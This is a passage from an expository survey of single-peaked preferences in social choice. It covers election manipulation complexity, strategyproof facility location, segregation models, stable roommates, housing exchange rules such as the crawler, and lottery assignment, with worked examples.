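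Plurality control by adding or deleting candidates can be solved in polynomial time when any fixed number of voters have ballots that don't fit the axis. It becomes NP-complete if every voter may have one favourite who doesn't fit the axis, even if the rest of the ballot does. Yang's *On the Complexity of Constructive Control Under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences* covers elections in which each ballot fits one of a few axes, or the candidates divide into a few groups and preferences are single-peaked within each group. Control by adding or deleting voters is NP-hard in these elections under most of the rules considered, even with very few axes or groups.

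Manipulation can become hard again even if every ballot fits the axis. *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery in Single-Peaked and Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Menon and Larson, 2015) finds that this often happens when voters may rank only their top few options. For example, suppose the axis is a, p, b, and a ballot naming one option gives it 1 point, while a ballot naming two gives them 2 and 1. Outsiders with total weight 21 name only a, others with total weight 21 name only b, and the coalition's members have weights 5, 4, 3 and 2. To reach first place, p needs 2 points from every unit of the coalition's weight, so each member must rank p first and also name a or b. That gives p 28 points, and the coalition must again split its weight 7–7, this time between a and b, so that neither passes p.

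### How much protection there was to lose

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so a fast method may still work on nearly all real elections, and there is a good deal of evidence that such methods exist.

The veto problem is hard only if the weights can be very large numbers. Otherwise a program can list every total weight that some group of coalition members can have, adding one member at a time. For 100 shareholders with ten million votes between them, that takes about a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

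In random elections, a coalition's size usually determines whether it can change the result. Walsh describes a theorem by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein that covers most rules giving points for places on the ballot and many ways of generating votes. As the number of voters n grows, a coalition much smaller than √n almost never has enough votes to change the result, and one much larger almost always does. With 10,000 voters, √n is 100. Computing whether a coalition can succeed is therefore interesting only when its size is near √n.

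Walsh's experiments with weighted veto elections also found that most manipulation problems were easy to solve. The hard ones had highly correlated votes and a nearly tied result, and adding one voter with an uncorrelated ballot made them easy. For the Borda rule with equally weighted voters, a simple greedy method uses at most one more manipulator than the minimum.

Faliszewski and colleagues defended the hardness results in 2011 by pointing out that, unless P equals NP, no fast heuristic can be right on all but a polynomial number of inputs of each length. But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so a heuristic could fail on far more than a polynomial number and still be right on almost all of them, as they acknowledge. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance to someone running an ordinary election.

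I would not conclude that single-peaked ballots make elections much more vulnerable to manipulation. The computational hardness they remove offered little protection, and the hardness that remains under the Borda rule and the single transferable vote offers little for the same reason. The fast algorithms also assume that the coalition knows every other ballot, which few real coalitions do.

A more direct defence would be to change the rule, since electing the median peak gives nobody a reason to lie when preferences are single-peaked. Faliszewski and colleagues reply that groups usually can't switch rules when they suspect their preferences are single-peaked, and that a dishonest official can still manipulate the result when every voter is honest. If five housemates want the house at 18, 19, 19, 21 and 22 degrees, the median is 19. Whoever decides who counts as a housemate can raise it to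 21 by admitting two more people who want 22.

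## Choosing a location

A town wants to build a library on a long, straight street. Each resident's preferences over sites are single-peaked, with the peak at their home. The town doesn't know the peaks, so it has to ask the residents, who may lie.

If the library is placed at the average of the residents' answers, a resident can gain by lying. Suppose three residents want the library at 30, 40 and 50. The average is 40, but if the first resident reports 0 instead of 30, the average falls to 30, where that resident wants the library.

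Under the median rule this lie achieves nothing, because the middle of 0, 40 and 50 is still 40. A resident to the left of the median can move it only by reporting a place to its right, which moves the median further from the resident's home. The reverse is true for residents on the right, and anyone at the median already has what they want. No group can lie together in a way that benefits every member. To move the median to the right, at least one resident whose home is at or to the left of it must report a place to its right, and that resident ends up worse off.

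Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The median rule is strategyproof despite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because it only has to work for single-peaked preferences.

### Moulin's phantom votes

Other rules are strategyproof too, such as always building at the leftmost reported peak. A Pareto-efficient rule never chooses a place if everyone prefers some other place, so it keeps the library between the leftmost and rightmost peaks. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) proved that a rule is strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto efficient exactly when it adds n − 1 fixed votes, called phantoms, to the n residents' peaks and chooses the median of all 2n − 1 values.

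Suppose the street runs from 0 to 1 and three residents have peaks at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The town then needs two phantoms, and their positions determine the outcome.

| Phantoms | All five values in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1 | 0.2, the plain median |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.1, 0.2, 1/3, 2/3, 0.9 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.1, 0.2, 1/2, 1/2, 0.9 | 1/2 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, the leftmost peak |

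The average of the three peaks is 0.4. The median with phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 is closer to this than the plain median is, and it equals the average whenever all three residents report an end of the street. Residents can pull the average toward their own peaks by exaggerating, but this doesn't work with the phantoms. If the resident at 0.9 reports 1, the average rises to 0.43, while the median with phantoms stays at 1/3.

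Phantoms are fixed in advance, so the argument for the median still holds when they are added. It is harder to show that no other rules qualify. Take any rule that meets Moulin's conditions and depends only on the peaks. Let $b_k$ be its outcome when k residents report the right end of the street and the rest report the left end. Efficiency fixes $b_0$ at 0 and $b_n$ at 1, and the remaining n − 1 values are the phantoms. They never decrease as k rises, because otherwise a resident who wanted the library as far right as possible would gain by reporting the left end.

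Under a strategyproof rule, a resident cannot change the outcome by reporting a different place on the same side of it. Suppose the outcome is y, and a resident switches from reporting p to reporting q, both to the right of y. If the outcome moved left, someone whose true peak was q would gain by reporting p. If it moved right, someone whose true peak was p might gain by reporting q, because single-peaked preferences allow a person to prefer any place to the right of the peak to any place to its left. Both cases contradict strategyproofness.

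We can therefore move every report to the end of the street on its own side of y without changing the outcome. If nobody's peak is at y and k residents' peaks are to its right, then y must be $b_k$. Besides $b_k$ itself, n − k peaks and k − 1 phantoms are at or to the left of y, and k peaks and n − 1 − k phantoms are at or to the right. Each group has n − 1 members, so y is the median of all the peaks and phantoms. A similar count covers the case where y is somebody's peak.

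Moulin assumed that residents report only their peaks. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that efficiency makes this assumption unnecessary, since any strategyproof and efficient rule for single-peaked preferences depends only on the peaks. The theorem also holds if the library can only go on certain plots. Without the efficiency requirement, the rules have n + 1 phantoms. If all the phantoms are in the same place, they outnumber the residents, and the library goes there whatever anyone reports.

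### What strategyproofness costs

A strategyproof rule may choose a worse place than the town could choose if it knew everyone's true peak. In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (2013; conference version 2009), Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed a way to measure this loss. They assume a resident's cost is the distance to the library. A rule's approximation ratio is the largest possible ratio of the cost of its choice to the lowest achievable cost, so a ratio of 1 means the rule is always optimal.

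If the town wants to minimise the total distance, the median has a ratio of 1, because moving the library any distance away from the median takes it that much further from at least half the residents and at most that much closer to the others.

If the town wants to minimise the longest distance, the best place for the library is halfway between the two outermost residents. Residents can easily manipulate this rule. If two residents live at 0 and 1, the second can report 2 and move the library from 1/2 to 1. The median's ratio is 2, because the median lies between the outermost residents, and the longest distance from any place between them is at most twice the longest distance from the midpoint.

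No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a longest distance less than twice the lowest possible. Suppose a rule places the library at y when residents report 0 and 1, and y is at least 1/2 (if not, the same argument works with the street reversed). Suppose the second resident really lives at y. The lowest possible longest distance is then y/2, so a rule with a ratio below 2 must place the library strictly between 0 and y. But then the second resident can report 1 and get the library at y, so the rule is not strategyproof.

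A lottery that chooses the leftmost and rightmost peaks with probability 1/4 each, and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2, reduces the ratio to 3/2. With residents at 0 and 1, the expected longest distance is 3/4, compared with 1/2 for the midpoint. If the resident at 1 reports a peak at 1 + d, the midpoint moves d/2 closer to them and the rightmost site moves d further away. The midpoint is twice as likely to be chosen, so these effects cancel out and the resident gains nothing by lying.

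Procaccia and Tennenholtz also proved that no strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 3/2. If residents live at 0 and 1, any lottery leaves at least one of them, say the one at 1, with an expected distance to the library of at least 1/2. If that resident lived at 2 instead, the library's expected distance from 1 would still have to be at least 1/2, because otherwise a resident at 1 would gain by reporting 2. The best longest distance is now 1, and moving the library away from the midpoint increases the longest distance by the same amount, so the lottery's expected longest distance is at least 3/2. However, the lottery relies on residents caring only about expected distance, a much stronger assumption than single-peaked preferences.

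With two libraries, each resident uses the nearer one. Finding the two best places is easy, as is choosing representatives along an axis. To minimize total distance, the program tries each of the n − 1 ways to split the residents into a left and a right group, places a library at each group's median, and keeps the best pair. But residents can change which split is chosen by misreporting where they live. Suppose one resident lives at 10, three at 20 and one at 29. Libraries at 10 and 20 give the lowest total distance, 9, all of it walked by the resident at 29. If this resident reports 31, the program chooses 20 and 31 instead, and the resident walks only 2.

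Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed building a library at each of the two outermost peaks. Nobody can gain by lying, because the outermost residents already have a library at their door and anyone else can only push a library further away. But if one resident lives at 0, ten at 1 and one at 100, the residents walk a total of 10, whereas libraries at 1 and 100 would reduce the total to 1. With n residents, the total can be up to n − 2 times the minimum. Fotakis and Tzamos proved that no strategyproof rule without a lottery can guarantee a lower ratio, according to *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021).

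The best ratios for strategyproof rules on a street are:

| Libraries | Total distance, no lottery | Total distance, lottery | Longest distance, no lottery | Longest distance, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Two | n − 2 | between 1.045 and 4 | 2 | at most 5/3 |

The bound of 4 comes from a lottery that builds the first library at a random resident's home and the second at another's, chosen with probability proportional to that home's distance from the first. *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2026) lowers the upper bound below 4, but it remains far above the lower bound of 1.045. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (2025) shows that without a lottery, the ratio grows in proportion to n even if the rule only has to keep a liar's gain within a constant factor, so the paper loosens the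 problem further.

The achievable ratio gets worse with more libraries. With three libraries and four residents, no anonymous strategyproof rule without a lottery has a finite ratio for total distance. Chan and colleagues also report that on a ring road, the ratio for even a single library grows in proportion to the number of residents, n. Building the library at a randomly chosen resident's home lowers the ratio to 2 − 2/n.

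Limiting the possible sites can also keep a majority vote from minimizing total distance. Suppose a library can only go at 0 or 1, two residents live at 0.49 and one lives at 1. A majority prefers 0, but the total distance is 1.98 there and only 1.02 at 1. If the town chose the site with the lower total, one of the residents at 0.49 could change the choice to 0 by reporting 0 as their location. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) studies two facilities with different uses, such as a school and a clinic, when only certain sites are available and some residents may need only one of the two. On a street, the best ratio a truthful rule can guarantee without a lottery is exactly 7 for total distance and 3 for longest distance. Neither ratio grows with the number of residents, but the ratio for total distance does when everyone goes to the nearer of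 two identical libraries.

### Facilities that nobody wants nearby

If the town is building a waste incinerator, residents have single-dipped preferences: each has a least-liked place, usually home, and likes other places more the further they are from it. Suppose the street runs from 0 to 100, two residents live at 20 and 80, and the town builds as far as possible from the nearest home. It chooses 50, which is 30 from each of them. If the resident at 80 falsely reports living at 75, the town chooses 47.5, which is 32.5 from that resident's actual home.

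Compromises of this kind always give residents a reason to lie. Gallo (2024), in *Anonymity and strategy-proofness on a domain of single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, recounts proofs by Barberà and colleagues and by Manjunath that a strategyproof rule for single-dipped preferences can choose between at most two places. The reason is simple when there is one resident. Whatever places are possible, the resident's favourite is one of the two outermost, because the resident always prefers to move further from the dip in either direction. A strategyproof rule therefore never chooses a place in between.

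The town can therefore do little more than name two places and hold a vote. If the rule is also anonymous, it must set a quota and choose the first place if at least that many residents prefer it. The winning place can be much closer to the residents overall than the losing one. Suppose the two places are the ends of the street, 0 and 100, and 51 residents live at 51 while 50 live at 0. The majority votes for 0, where the residents' distances from the incinerator add up to 2,601. At 100 they would add up to 7,499. Chan and colleagues report that majority voting always achieves at least a third of the greatest possible total, and that no strategyproof rule without a lottery can guarantee more.

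Some residents want a train station close by for commuting, while others want it far away because of the noise. If each resident may have any single-peaked or any single-dipped preference, then, as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, only a dictatorship is strategyproof once three or more places are possible. In 2024, Jorge Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues found strategyproof rules that aren't dictatorial by assuming that the town knows who wants the station nearby and who doesn't, but not where each person's peak or dip is. Gallo then asked which of these rules treat people on the same side equally. Full anonymity can't apply here, because swapping a supporter's ranking with an opponent's would give each a kind of preference the town knows they don't have.

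Gallo's rules first take the median of the supporters' peaks and a set of phantoms, with one more phantom than there are supporters. A phantom can be a single place or a pair of neighbouring places, and a pair counts as lying between its two places. If the median is a single place, the station goes there. If it is a pair, everyone votes between the two places, and the left one wins only if it reaches one quota among supporters and another among opponents.

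Suppose there are three sites, 1, 2 and 3, and two supporters have peaks at 1 and 3. Let the phantoms be 1, the pair (2,3), and 3. The median of the five values 1, 1, (2,3), 3, 3 is the pair, so the choice is between sites 2 and 3. Three opponents live at 1, 3 and 3. The one at 1 prefers site 3, and the other two prefer site 2. If site 2 needs the backing of one supporter and two opponents, it wins, because the supporter with a peak at 1 also prefers it to site 3. Opponents can therefore move the outcome by only one step along the list of possible sites, though neighbouring sites may be far apart. With no supporters, only one phantom is left, and the outcome is always one of at most two places, as it must be when all preferences are single-dipped.

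The assumption that the town knows which side each resident is on is strong. A planner can perhaps guess this from commuting records, but a resident who could misreport their side might gain by doing so.

### Choosing neighbours

Residents also choose where to live. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling modelled people of two types who live on a line or a grid and move if too few of their neighbours are of their own type. Neighbourhoods became strongly segregated even when everyone was content to be in a local minority. Schelling's residents never mind having too many neighbours of their own type. *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability* (Bilò, Bilò and colleagues, 2022) instead gives residents a single-peaked preference over the share of neighbours of their own type.

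The evidence for this change comes from the US General Social Survey. In 1982, 54% of black respondents preferred a neighbourhood that was half black and half white, and 14% chose an all-black one. The later evidence is weaker. In 2018, 82% of all respondents, most of them white, did not oppose living where half their neighbours were black, but only 33% favoured it.

In the model, homes form a network, and everyone has the same ideal share of their own type in their neighbourhood, counting themselves. Two people swap homes if both gain, and a placement is stable when no such swap remains. Bilò and colleagues proved that swapping always ends in a stable placement if the ideal share is at most one half and no two homes differ by more than one in their number of neighbours. Each swap reduces the number of neighbouring pairs of the same type, so there can't be more swaps than links in the network.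 When the ideal share is exactly one half, a stable placement also exists whenever the homes can be divided into two sets with links only between the sets.

If the ideal share is above one half, there may be no stable placement, for example when three blue and three red residents live on a ring of six homes.

| Placement around the ring | Who wants to swap | Share of own type, before and after |
|---|---|---|
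| BBBRRR | the middle blue and the middle red | 1 to 1/3 |
| BRBRBR | the third and fourth residents | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| BRRBBR | the first and sixth residents | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| RRRBBB | the middle red and the middle blue | 1 to 1/3 |

Every other placement is a rotation or reflection of one of these, so the swapping never has to end. The first swap depends on the model's assumption that people with only similar neighbours get zero satisfaction. Residents would then rather be outnumbered two to one than live entirely among their own type, even if their ideal share is 90%. The survey answers don't establish this preference, and without it the separated placement in the first row could be stable.

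*Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2023) studies a version with empty homes, where one person can move without swapping with another. If people's ideal share of their own type, counting themselves, is at least one half, two red residents and one blue resident on a ring of five homes never settle. When the blue resident lives between the two reds, the share of blue is 1/3, and moving to the far side of one red raises it to 1/2. The other red now has no neighbours, which the model treats as being surrounded by one's own type, and moves next to the blue resident, who is then between two reds again. But a ring always has a stable placement when people want as many similar neighbours as possible.

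Some networks have a stable placement for any ideal share. Suppose a network contains a set of homes, no two of them linked, that is large enough to hold all the blue residents and all the vacancies. If the red residents fill every other home, each vacancy has only red neighbours, so no red resident wants to move there. The blue residents have only red neighbours wherever they live in the set, so they can take the homes they like best, and then no one wants to move.

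Even where a stable placement exists, people moving one at a time may never reach it. Friedrich and colleagues found endless cycles of improving moves for every ideal share, and proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such moves can lead from a given starting point to a stable placement. Single-peaked preferences help a town choose a library site because each resident's ranking of the sites stays the same whatever the others report. When residents choose homes, the value of a home changes whenever a neighbour moves, so there is no fixed order of homes from which to take a median. *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (2025) also finds cycles when residents want as many different types of neighbour as possible.

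Similar trouble arises when people choose a shared place such as a school. In *Stability in Single-Peaked Strategic Resource Selection Games* (Zeiler, 2025), each family chooses among the schools within reach, and every family wants the same share of its own type at its school. If the links between families and reachable schools form a binary tree, a stable outcome is guaranteed only if this ideal share is at least 3/5 when families ignore the effect of their own arrival, or at most 1/2 when they allow for it.

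*An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) proves that improving moves always end if everyone wants the share of their own type to be as high as possible, or if everyone wants it as low as possible. The proof assigns each outcome a number that measures how mixed the groups are, and shows that every improving move changes this number in the same direction. No such number can exist for single-peaked preferences in general, because it would guarantee a stable outcome, and Zeiler found cases that have none.

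## Pairing roommates and exchanging houses

Students who are moving into double rooms each rank all the others as possible roommates. A pairing is stable if no two students would both rather live with each other than with the roommates they have. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley posed this stable roommates problem in 1962 and showed that some sets of rankings have no stable pairing. Four students are enough:

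| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | d |
| b | c | a | d |
| c | a | b | d |
| d | a | b | c |

Whoever lives with d can find someone better who is willing to move. If a lives with d, c would leave b for a. If b lives with d, a would leave c for b. If c lives with d, b would leave a for c. If we add each student's own name at the top of their list, a, b and c rank one another abc, bca and cab, and these rankings produce a majority cycle.

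When the rankings have no ties, the algorithm in Irving (1985), *An Efficient Algorithm for the "Stable Roommates" Problem*, finds a stable pairing or shows that none exists. For n students it takes time proportional to n², about as long as reading the rankings takes. Eytan Ronn proved in 1990 that when ties are allowed, deciding whether a stable pairing exists is NP-complete.

With ties, two students upset a pairing only if each strictly prefers the other to their current roommate. Suppose a likes b and c equally. Pairing a with c and b with d is now stable, because a has no reason to leave c for b. Breaking the tie in favour of c leads to this pairing, but breaking it in favour of b gives the table above, which has no stable pairing. A pairing is stable exactly when it is stable under some way of breaking all the ties, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of ties.

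### Roommates on a line

Bartholdi and Trick's 1986 paper on testing rankings for single-peakedness also dealt with roommates. They assumed that each person has a position on a line and a single-peaked ranking that peaks at that position. Students might be ordered by bedtime, for example, with everyone wanting a roommate who keeps similar hours. Exactly one stable pairing then exists.

Each person's first choice is one of their immediate neighbours on the line, because anyone else stands beyond a neighbour. The leftmost person chooses the person to their right, and the rightmost person chooses the person to their left. Going from left to right, the first person who chooses their left neighbour comes just after someone who chooses their right neighbour, so these two choose each other.

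These two must live together in any stable pairing, since otherwise they would both leave their roommates for each other. We pair them and remove them from the line. The remaining rankings are still single-peaked, so the same argument gives the next pair, and we repeat this until nobody is left. Every pair was forced, so no other pairing can be stable. This one is stable because each person got their favourite among those still on the line. They could only prefer someone who left earlier, and that person prefers their own roommate.

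Suppose four people at positions 0, 3, 4 and 9 rank one another by distance. The people at 3 and 4 choose each other, which leaves 0 and 9 to share a room although each ranks the other last. Pairing 0 with 3 and 4 with 9 would reduce the total distance between roommates from 10 to 8 and the longest from 9 to 5, but 3 and 4 would leave their roommates to live together.

Bartholdi and Trick stated that this method runs in time proportional to n. *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences* (Bredereck and colleagues, 2020) corrects this to n², because someone whose nearest neighbours have all been paired may have to read past many names before reaching a person who is still free. Irving's algorithm already takes time proportional to n² on arbitrary rankings without ties, so when there are no ties, the line guarantees that a stable pairing exists but doesn't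 make one much faster to find.

The line helps more when there are ties. Bredereck and colleagues show that a stable pairing still always exists if everyone ranks everyone else. We can break each person's ties so that the ranking stays single-peaked, for instance by putting tied people on the left before those on the right, and nearer people before further ones on the same side. The pairing that is stable for the new rankings is also stable for the old ones, because breaking ties keeps every strict preference. With ties, the stable pairing may no longer be unique. If people at 0, 1, 2 and 3 rank by distance, pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 is stable, but so is pairing 1 with 2 and 0 with 3.

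The guarantee fails when people may refuse some roommates. Suppose a, b, c, d and e stand on the line in that order, and the only pairs willing to live together are ab, ac, be, cd and de. Let a prefer b to c, b prefer e to a, e prefer d to b, d prefer c to e, and c prefer a to d. All these choices fit the line. At least one of the five must live alone. Whoever that is, one of the others ranks them first and would rather move in with them.

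An extension of Irving's algorithm can still quickly decide whether a stable pairing exists if the rankings have no ties. When there are both ties and refusals, the problem is NP-complete again, which Bredereck and colleagues proved even for preferences that are both single-peaked and single-crossing.

### Roommates who may live alone

Bartholdi and Trick's argument works only if each person's preferences peak at their own position. In the four-student example with no stable pairing, every student's ranking of the other three is single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, but c's first choice is a, who is not next to c on the axis.

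*Roommates with Convex Preferences* (Bade 2025) lets a person's ideal roommate be anywhere on the line, but it also lets people live alone and treats living alone as an option at the person's own position. If the line runs from quiet to sociable, for example, a shy student may want a much more sociable roommate. Under these assumptions a stable arrangement always exists, as Chung had already shown. If a student's ideal roommate is to their right, living alone lies between that ideal and everyone on their left, so they would rather live alone than with anyone on their left. Two people are therefore willing to live together only if the one on the left wants someone further right and the one on the right wants someone further left. This turns the problem into matching two separate groups, for which Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists.

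Even with these preferences, though, no rule that always chooses a stable arrangement is strategyproof. Suppose persons 1 and 2 look right and persons 3 and 4 look left. Person 1 prefers 3 to 4, person 2 prefers 4 to 3, person 3 prefers 2 to 1, and person 4 prefers 1 to 2. One of the two stable arrangements pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and the other pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3.

If the rule picks the arrangement with 1 and 3 together, person 3 can claim to prefer living alone to living with 1. Then only the other arrangement is stable, so 3 gets person 2. If the rule picks the other arrangement, person 1 can gain by claiming to prefer living alone to living with 4. Bade therefore gives up stability. Bade's rule starts with everyone single and makes small changes that leave some people better off and nobody worse off. The rule is strategyproof and efficient, and nobody ends up with a roommate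 they like less than living alone. Without single-peaked preferences, no rule has all three properties.

### Top trading cycles

Now suppose each person owns one house and wants to trade it for a better one, without money changing hands. The same problem arises with parking spaces along a street and time slots for shared equipment. A rule is individually rational if nobody ends up with a house they like less than their own.

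Shapley and Herbert Scarf published the standard rule, top trading cycles, in 1974 and credited it to Gale. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite house, who may be themselves. This always creates at least one circle of people, each pointing to the next. Everyone in a circle takes their favourite house and leaves, and the others repeat the process with the remaining houses. The rule is efficient, individually rational and strategyproof. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that no other rule has these three properties when people may rank the houses in any order.

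Suppose houses 1, 2 and 3 are numbered in order of size, and each person has the same number as the house they own. Person 1 wants house 3, while persons 2 and 3 both want house 1. Under top trading cycles, persons 1 and 3 point to each other and swap, and person 2 keeps house 2.

Ma's theorem depends on which houses people can claim to reject. If all rankings are allowed, persons 1 and 3 can each claim that they would accept only the other's house or their own. Any efficient and individually rational rule then has to let them swap, because person 2 can't have house 1 without leaving person 1 or person 3 with a house they reject. A strategyproof rule must give them the same houses when they report their true rankings, since otherwise they would gain by making the claim. With single-peaked preferences, neither of them can make this claim. Someone who owns house 3 and wants house 1 must also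 prefer house 2 to house 3, because house 2 lies between the other two. Other rules can therefore be efficient, individually rational and strategyproof too.

### The crawler

Bade (2018), in *Matching with single-peaked preferences*, found such a rule and named it the crawler. It goes through the owners from the smallest house to the largest. Anyone who would prefer a larger house passes. The first person who doesn't takes their favourite of the remaining houses and leaves with it. If that house is smaller than the one they held, its owner and everyone whose house is between the two in size each move up to the next remaining house. The rule then starts again from the smallest remaining house.

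In the example, person 1 passes and person 2 takes house 1, so person 1 crawls to house 2. In the second round, person 1 still wants house 3 and passes. Person 3's favourite, house 1, is gone, so they take house 2, and person 1 crawls to house 3. Person 1 gets the same house as under top trading cycles. The crawler gives person 2 their favourite house and person 3 their second choice, while top trading cycles gives person 3 their favourite and person 2 their second choice.

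The crawler is efficient because each person who leaves takes their favourite remaining house. It is individually rational because people crawl only to houses they prefer to the one they held. People also gain nothing by lying. Someone who honestly passes ends up with a house between the one they hold and their favourite remaining house. If they took a house now instead, it would be no larger than the one they hold, so they could do no better than the worst result of passing.

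Economists call a rule with this property obviously strategyproof. For arbitrary preferences and more than two people, no efficient and individually rational rule for exchanging houses is obviously strategyproof. For single-peaked preferences, Bade shows that top trading cycles is obviously strategyproof only with fewer than four people. The median rule for choosing a site is strategyproof but not obviously strategyproof.

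Bade thought that going through the houses from the largest down would give another rule, but *The crawler* (Tamura and Hosseini, 2022) proves that the result is always the same. Other rules have the same properties, including some in which people occasionally jump to a much better house instead of crawling.

The crawler also makes dishonest reports less of a concern for the group. *The lattice structure of the crawler* (Kurashita, 2026) studies Nash equilibria, sets of reports where nobody can gain by changing only their own. Under the crawler, every equilibrium leaves each person no better off than honest reporting would, and no worse off than not trading.

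Top trading cycles doesn't guarantee this. In one of Kurashita's examples, persons 1 and 2 rank the houses 3, 2, 1 and person 3 ranks them 2, 1, 3. If everyone is honest, persons 2 and 3 swap. But if person 2 claims to like house 2 best and person 3 claims to like house 1 best, persons 1 and 3 swap, and neither person 2 nor person 3 can gain by changing their report alone. Under the crawler, person 2 could gain by reporting house 3 as their favorite. Person 3 would then take house 1, and persons 1 and 2 would each move up one house, giving person 2 house 3.

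All these guarantees depend on everyone's preferences being single-peaked in the order of the houses. Suppose person 1 ranks the houses 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, so the middle house is last. Person 2 wants house 1, and person 3 wants to stay in house 3. Person 1 passes, crawls to house 2 when person 2 takes house 1, and ends up worse off than at the start because person 3 keeps house 3.

### Trading in pairs

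People could also trade without a central rule, by swapping houses whenever two people would both gain. With arbitrary preferences, this can get stuck. Suppose a most wants b's house, b most wants c's, and c most wants a's, and each ranks their own house second. No swap between two of them benefits both, although a three-way trade would give everyone their favourite.

Damamme and colleagues showed that single-peaked preferences rule this out, so swaps between pairs always lead to an efficient outcome. The proof resembles the one for roommates on a line. Suppose a trade would benefit everyone in it, and list the traders in the order of the houses they hold. The leftmost trader wants to move right and the rightmost wants to move left, so somewhere in the list a trader who wants to move right comes just before one who wants to move left. No house in the trade lies between theirs, so each holds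 either the house the other wants or one on the way to it. Because their preferences are single-peaked, both gain by swapping.

*Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets* (Beynier and colleagues, 2019) shows that swaps of this kind can reach the outcomes of both top trading cycles and the crawler. In the three-house example where the two rules differ, the outcome depends on who trades first. If persons 1 and 3 swap first, no further swap is possible and the result is that of top trading cycles. If persons 1 and 2 swap first, persons 1 and 3 can still gain by swapping, which gives the crawler's result. The order of the swaps therefore favours some traders over others, and they may compete to be first.

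### Handing out houses by lottery

If nobody owns a house at the start, a planner has to allocate the houses. Single-peaked preferences may help if the planner only has to compute a good allocation. *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (Keinan, Torkan and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies an algorithm that repeatedly matches users to options under a budget and learns from the results. Finding the best matching is NP-hard in general but easy when users' preferences are single-peaked.

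Single-peaked preferences help less when a planner has to ask people what they want and treat them fairly. Two people with the same preferences can't both have their favourite house, so the planner needs a lottery to be fair. We would like the lottery to be efficient and strategyproof, and to give people with the same ranking the same chances, using only people's rankings of the houses. Since we know only rankings, we count one set of chances as at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of the favourite house, of one of the top two, of one of the top three, and so on.

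One obvious lottery draws a random order and lets people choose in turn. It is strategyproof and fair, but another lottery can sometimes give everyone better chances. Suppose two people rank four houses abcd and the other two rank them badc, which are both single-peaked on the axis c, a, b, d. The random order gives each person who ranks them abcd a 5/12 chance of a, 1/12 of b, 5/12 of c and 1/12 of d. Everyone would be better off if these two each had a 1/2 chance of a and a 1/2 chance of c, and the other two each had a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/2 chance of d.

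Another method treats the chances of getting each house as a cake. Everyone eats from the cake of their favourite house at the same speed, and moves on to their next choice when it runs out. This is efficient but not strategyproof. Suppose three people rank the houses abc, bac and bca, all single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. If everyone is honest, the first gets a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of c. By reporting bac instead, the first can reduce their chance of c, their last choice, to 1/6.

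Anna Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that with four or more people and arbitrary rankings, no lottery rule has all three properties. Kasajima (2013), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible goods with single-peaked preferences*, found that this is still true when everyone's preferences are single-peaked.

Chang and Chun (2016), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences*, proved the same even when everyone has the same peak. Their proof needs only rankings that differ in the place of a single object. With four parking spaces, these could be 2134, 2314 and 2341. If all four people rank the spaces 2314, fairness requires giving each a 1/4 chance of every space. Suppose one person changes to 2134. That person's chances of spaces 2 and 4 must stay at 1/4, because otherwise somebody with one of the two rankings would gain by reporting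 the other. That person can't keep any chance of space 3, because trading it for someone else's chance of space 1 would benefit both. So that person has a 1/2 chance of space 1.

Steps like this also fix the chances when two people rank the spaces 2134, one ranks them 2314 and one ranks them 2341. The chances of getting space 4 must then be 5/24, 5/24, 1/4 and 1/4. These add up to 11/12, but they should add up to 1 because somebody has to get space 4.

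Assigning the houses at random and then running the crawler doesn't avoid the impossibility. Tamura and Hosseini proved that this gives everyone exactly the same chance of getting each house as letting people choose in a random order, so it is inefficient in the same way.

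## Forming stable groups when only group size matters

Unlike pairs of roommates or houses with one occupant each, many groups have no fixed size. Suppose thirty people at a workshop split into discussion groups for an afternoon and may form as many groups as they like. Some want a large, lively group, some want two or three partners, and some would rather work alone.

A hedonic game is a model in which people divide into groups and each person cares only about the group they join. Jacques Drèze and Joseph Greenberg introduced the idea in 1980. In general, each person has to rank every group they could belong to, which for a workshop of thirty people means more than 500 million groups. If preferences are anonymous, meaning that only a group's size matters, each person has to rank only 30 possible sizes.

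Group sizes already come in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, so there is no need to search for an axis. Preferences that are single-peaked in this order are called naturally single-peaked.

### Three kinds of stability

A partition divides everyone into groups. It is Nash stable if nobody would gain by joining another group or going off on their own while everyone else stays put. The definition assumes that groups can't turn anyone away, as at a workshop where all the rooms are open.

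A partition is individually stable if nobody can gain by moving to another group without making one of its members worse off. Members can therefore veto newcomers, as in the European Union, where admitting a country requires the approval of every existing member.

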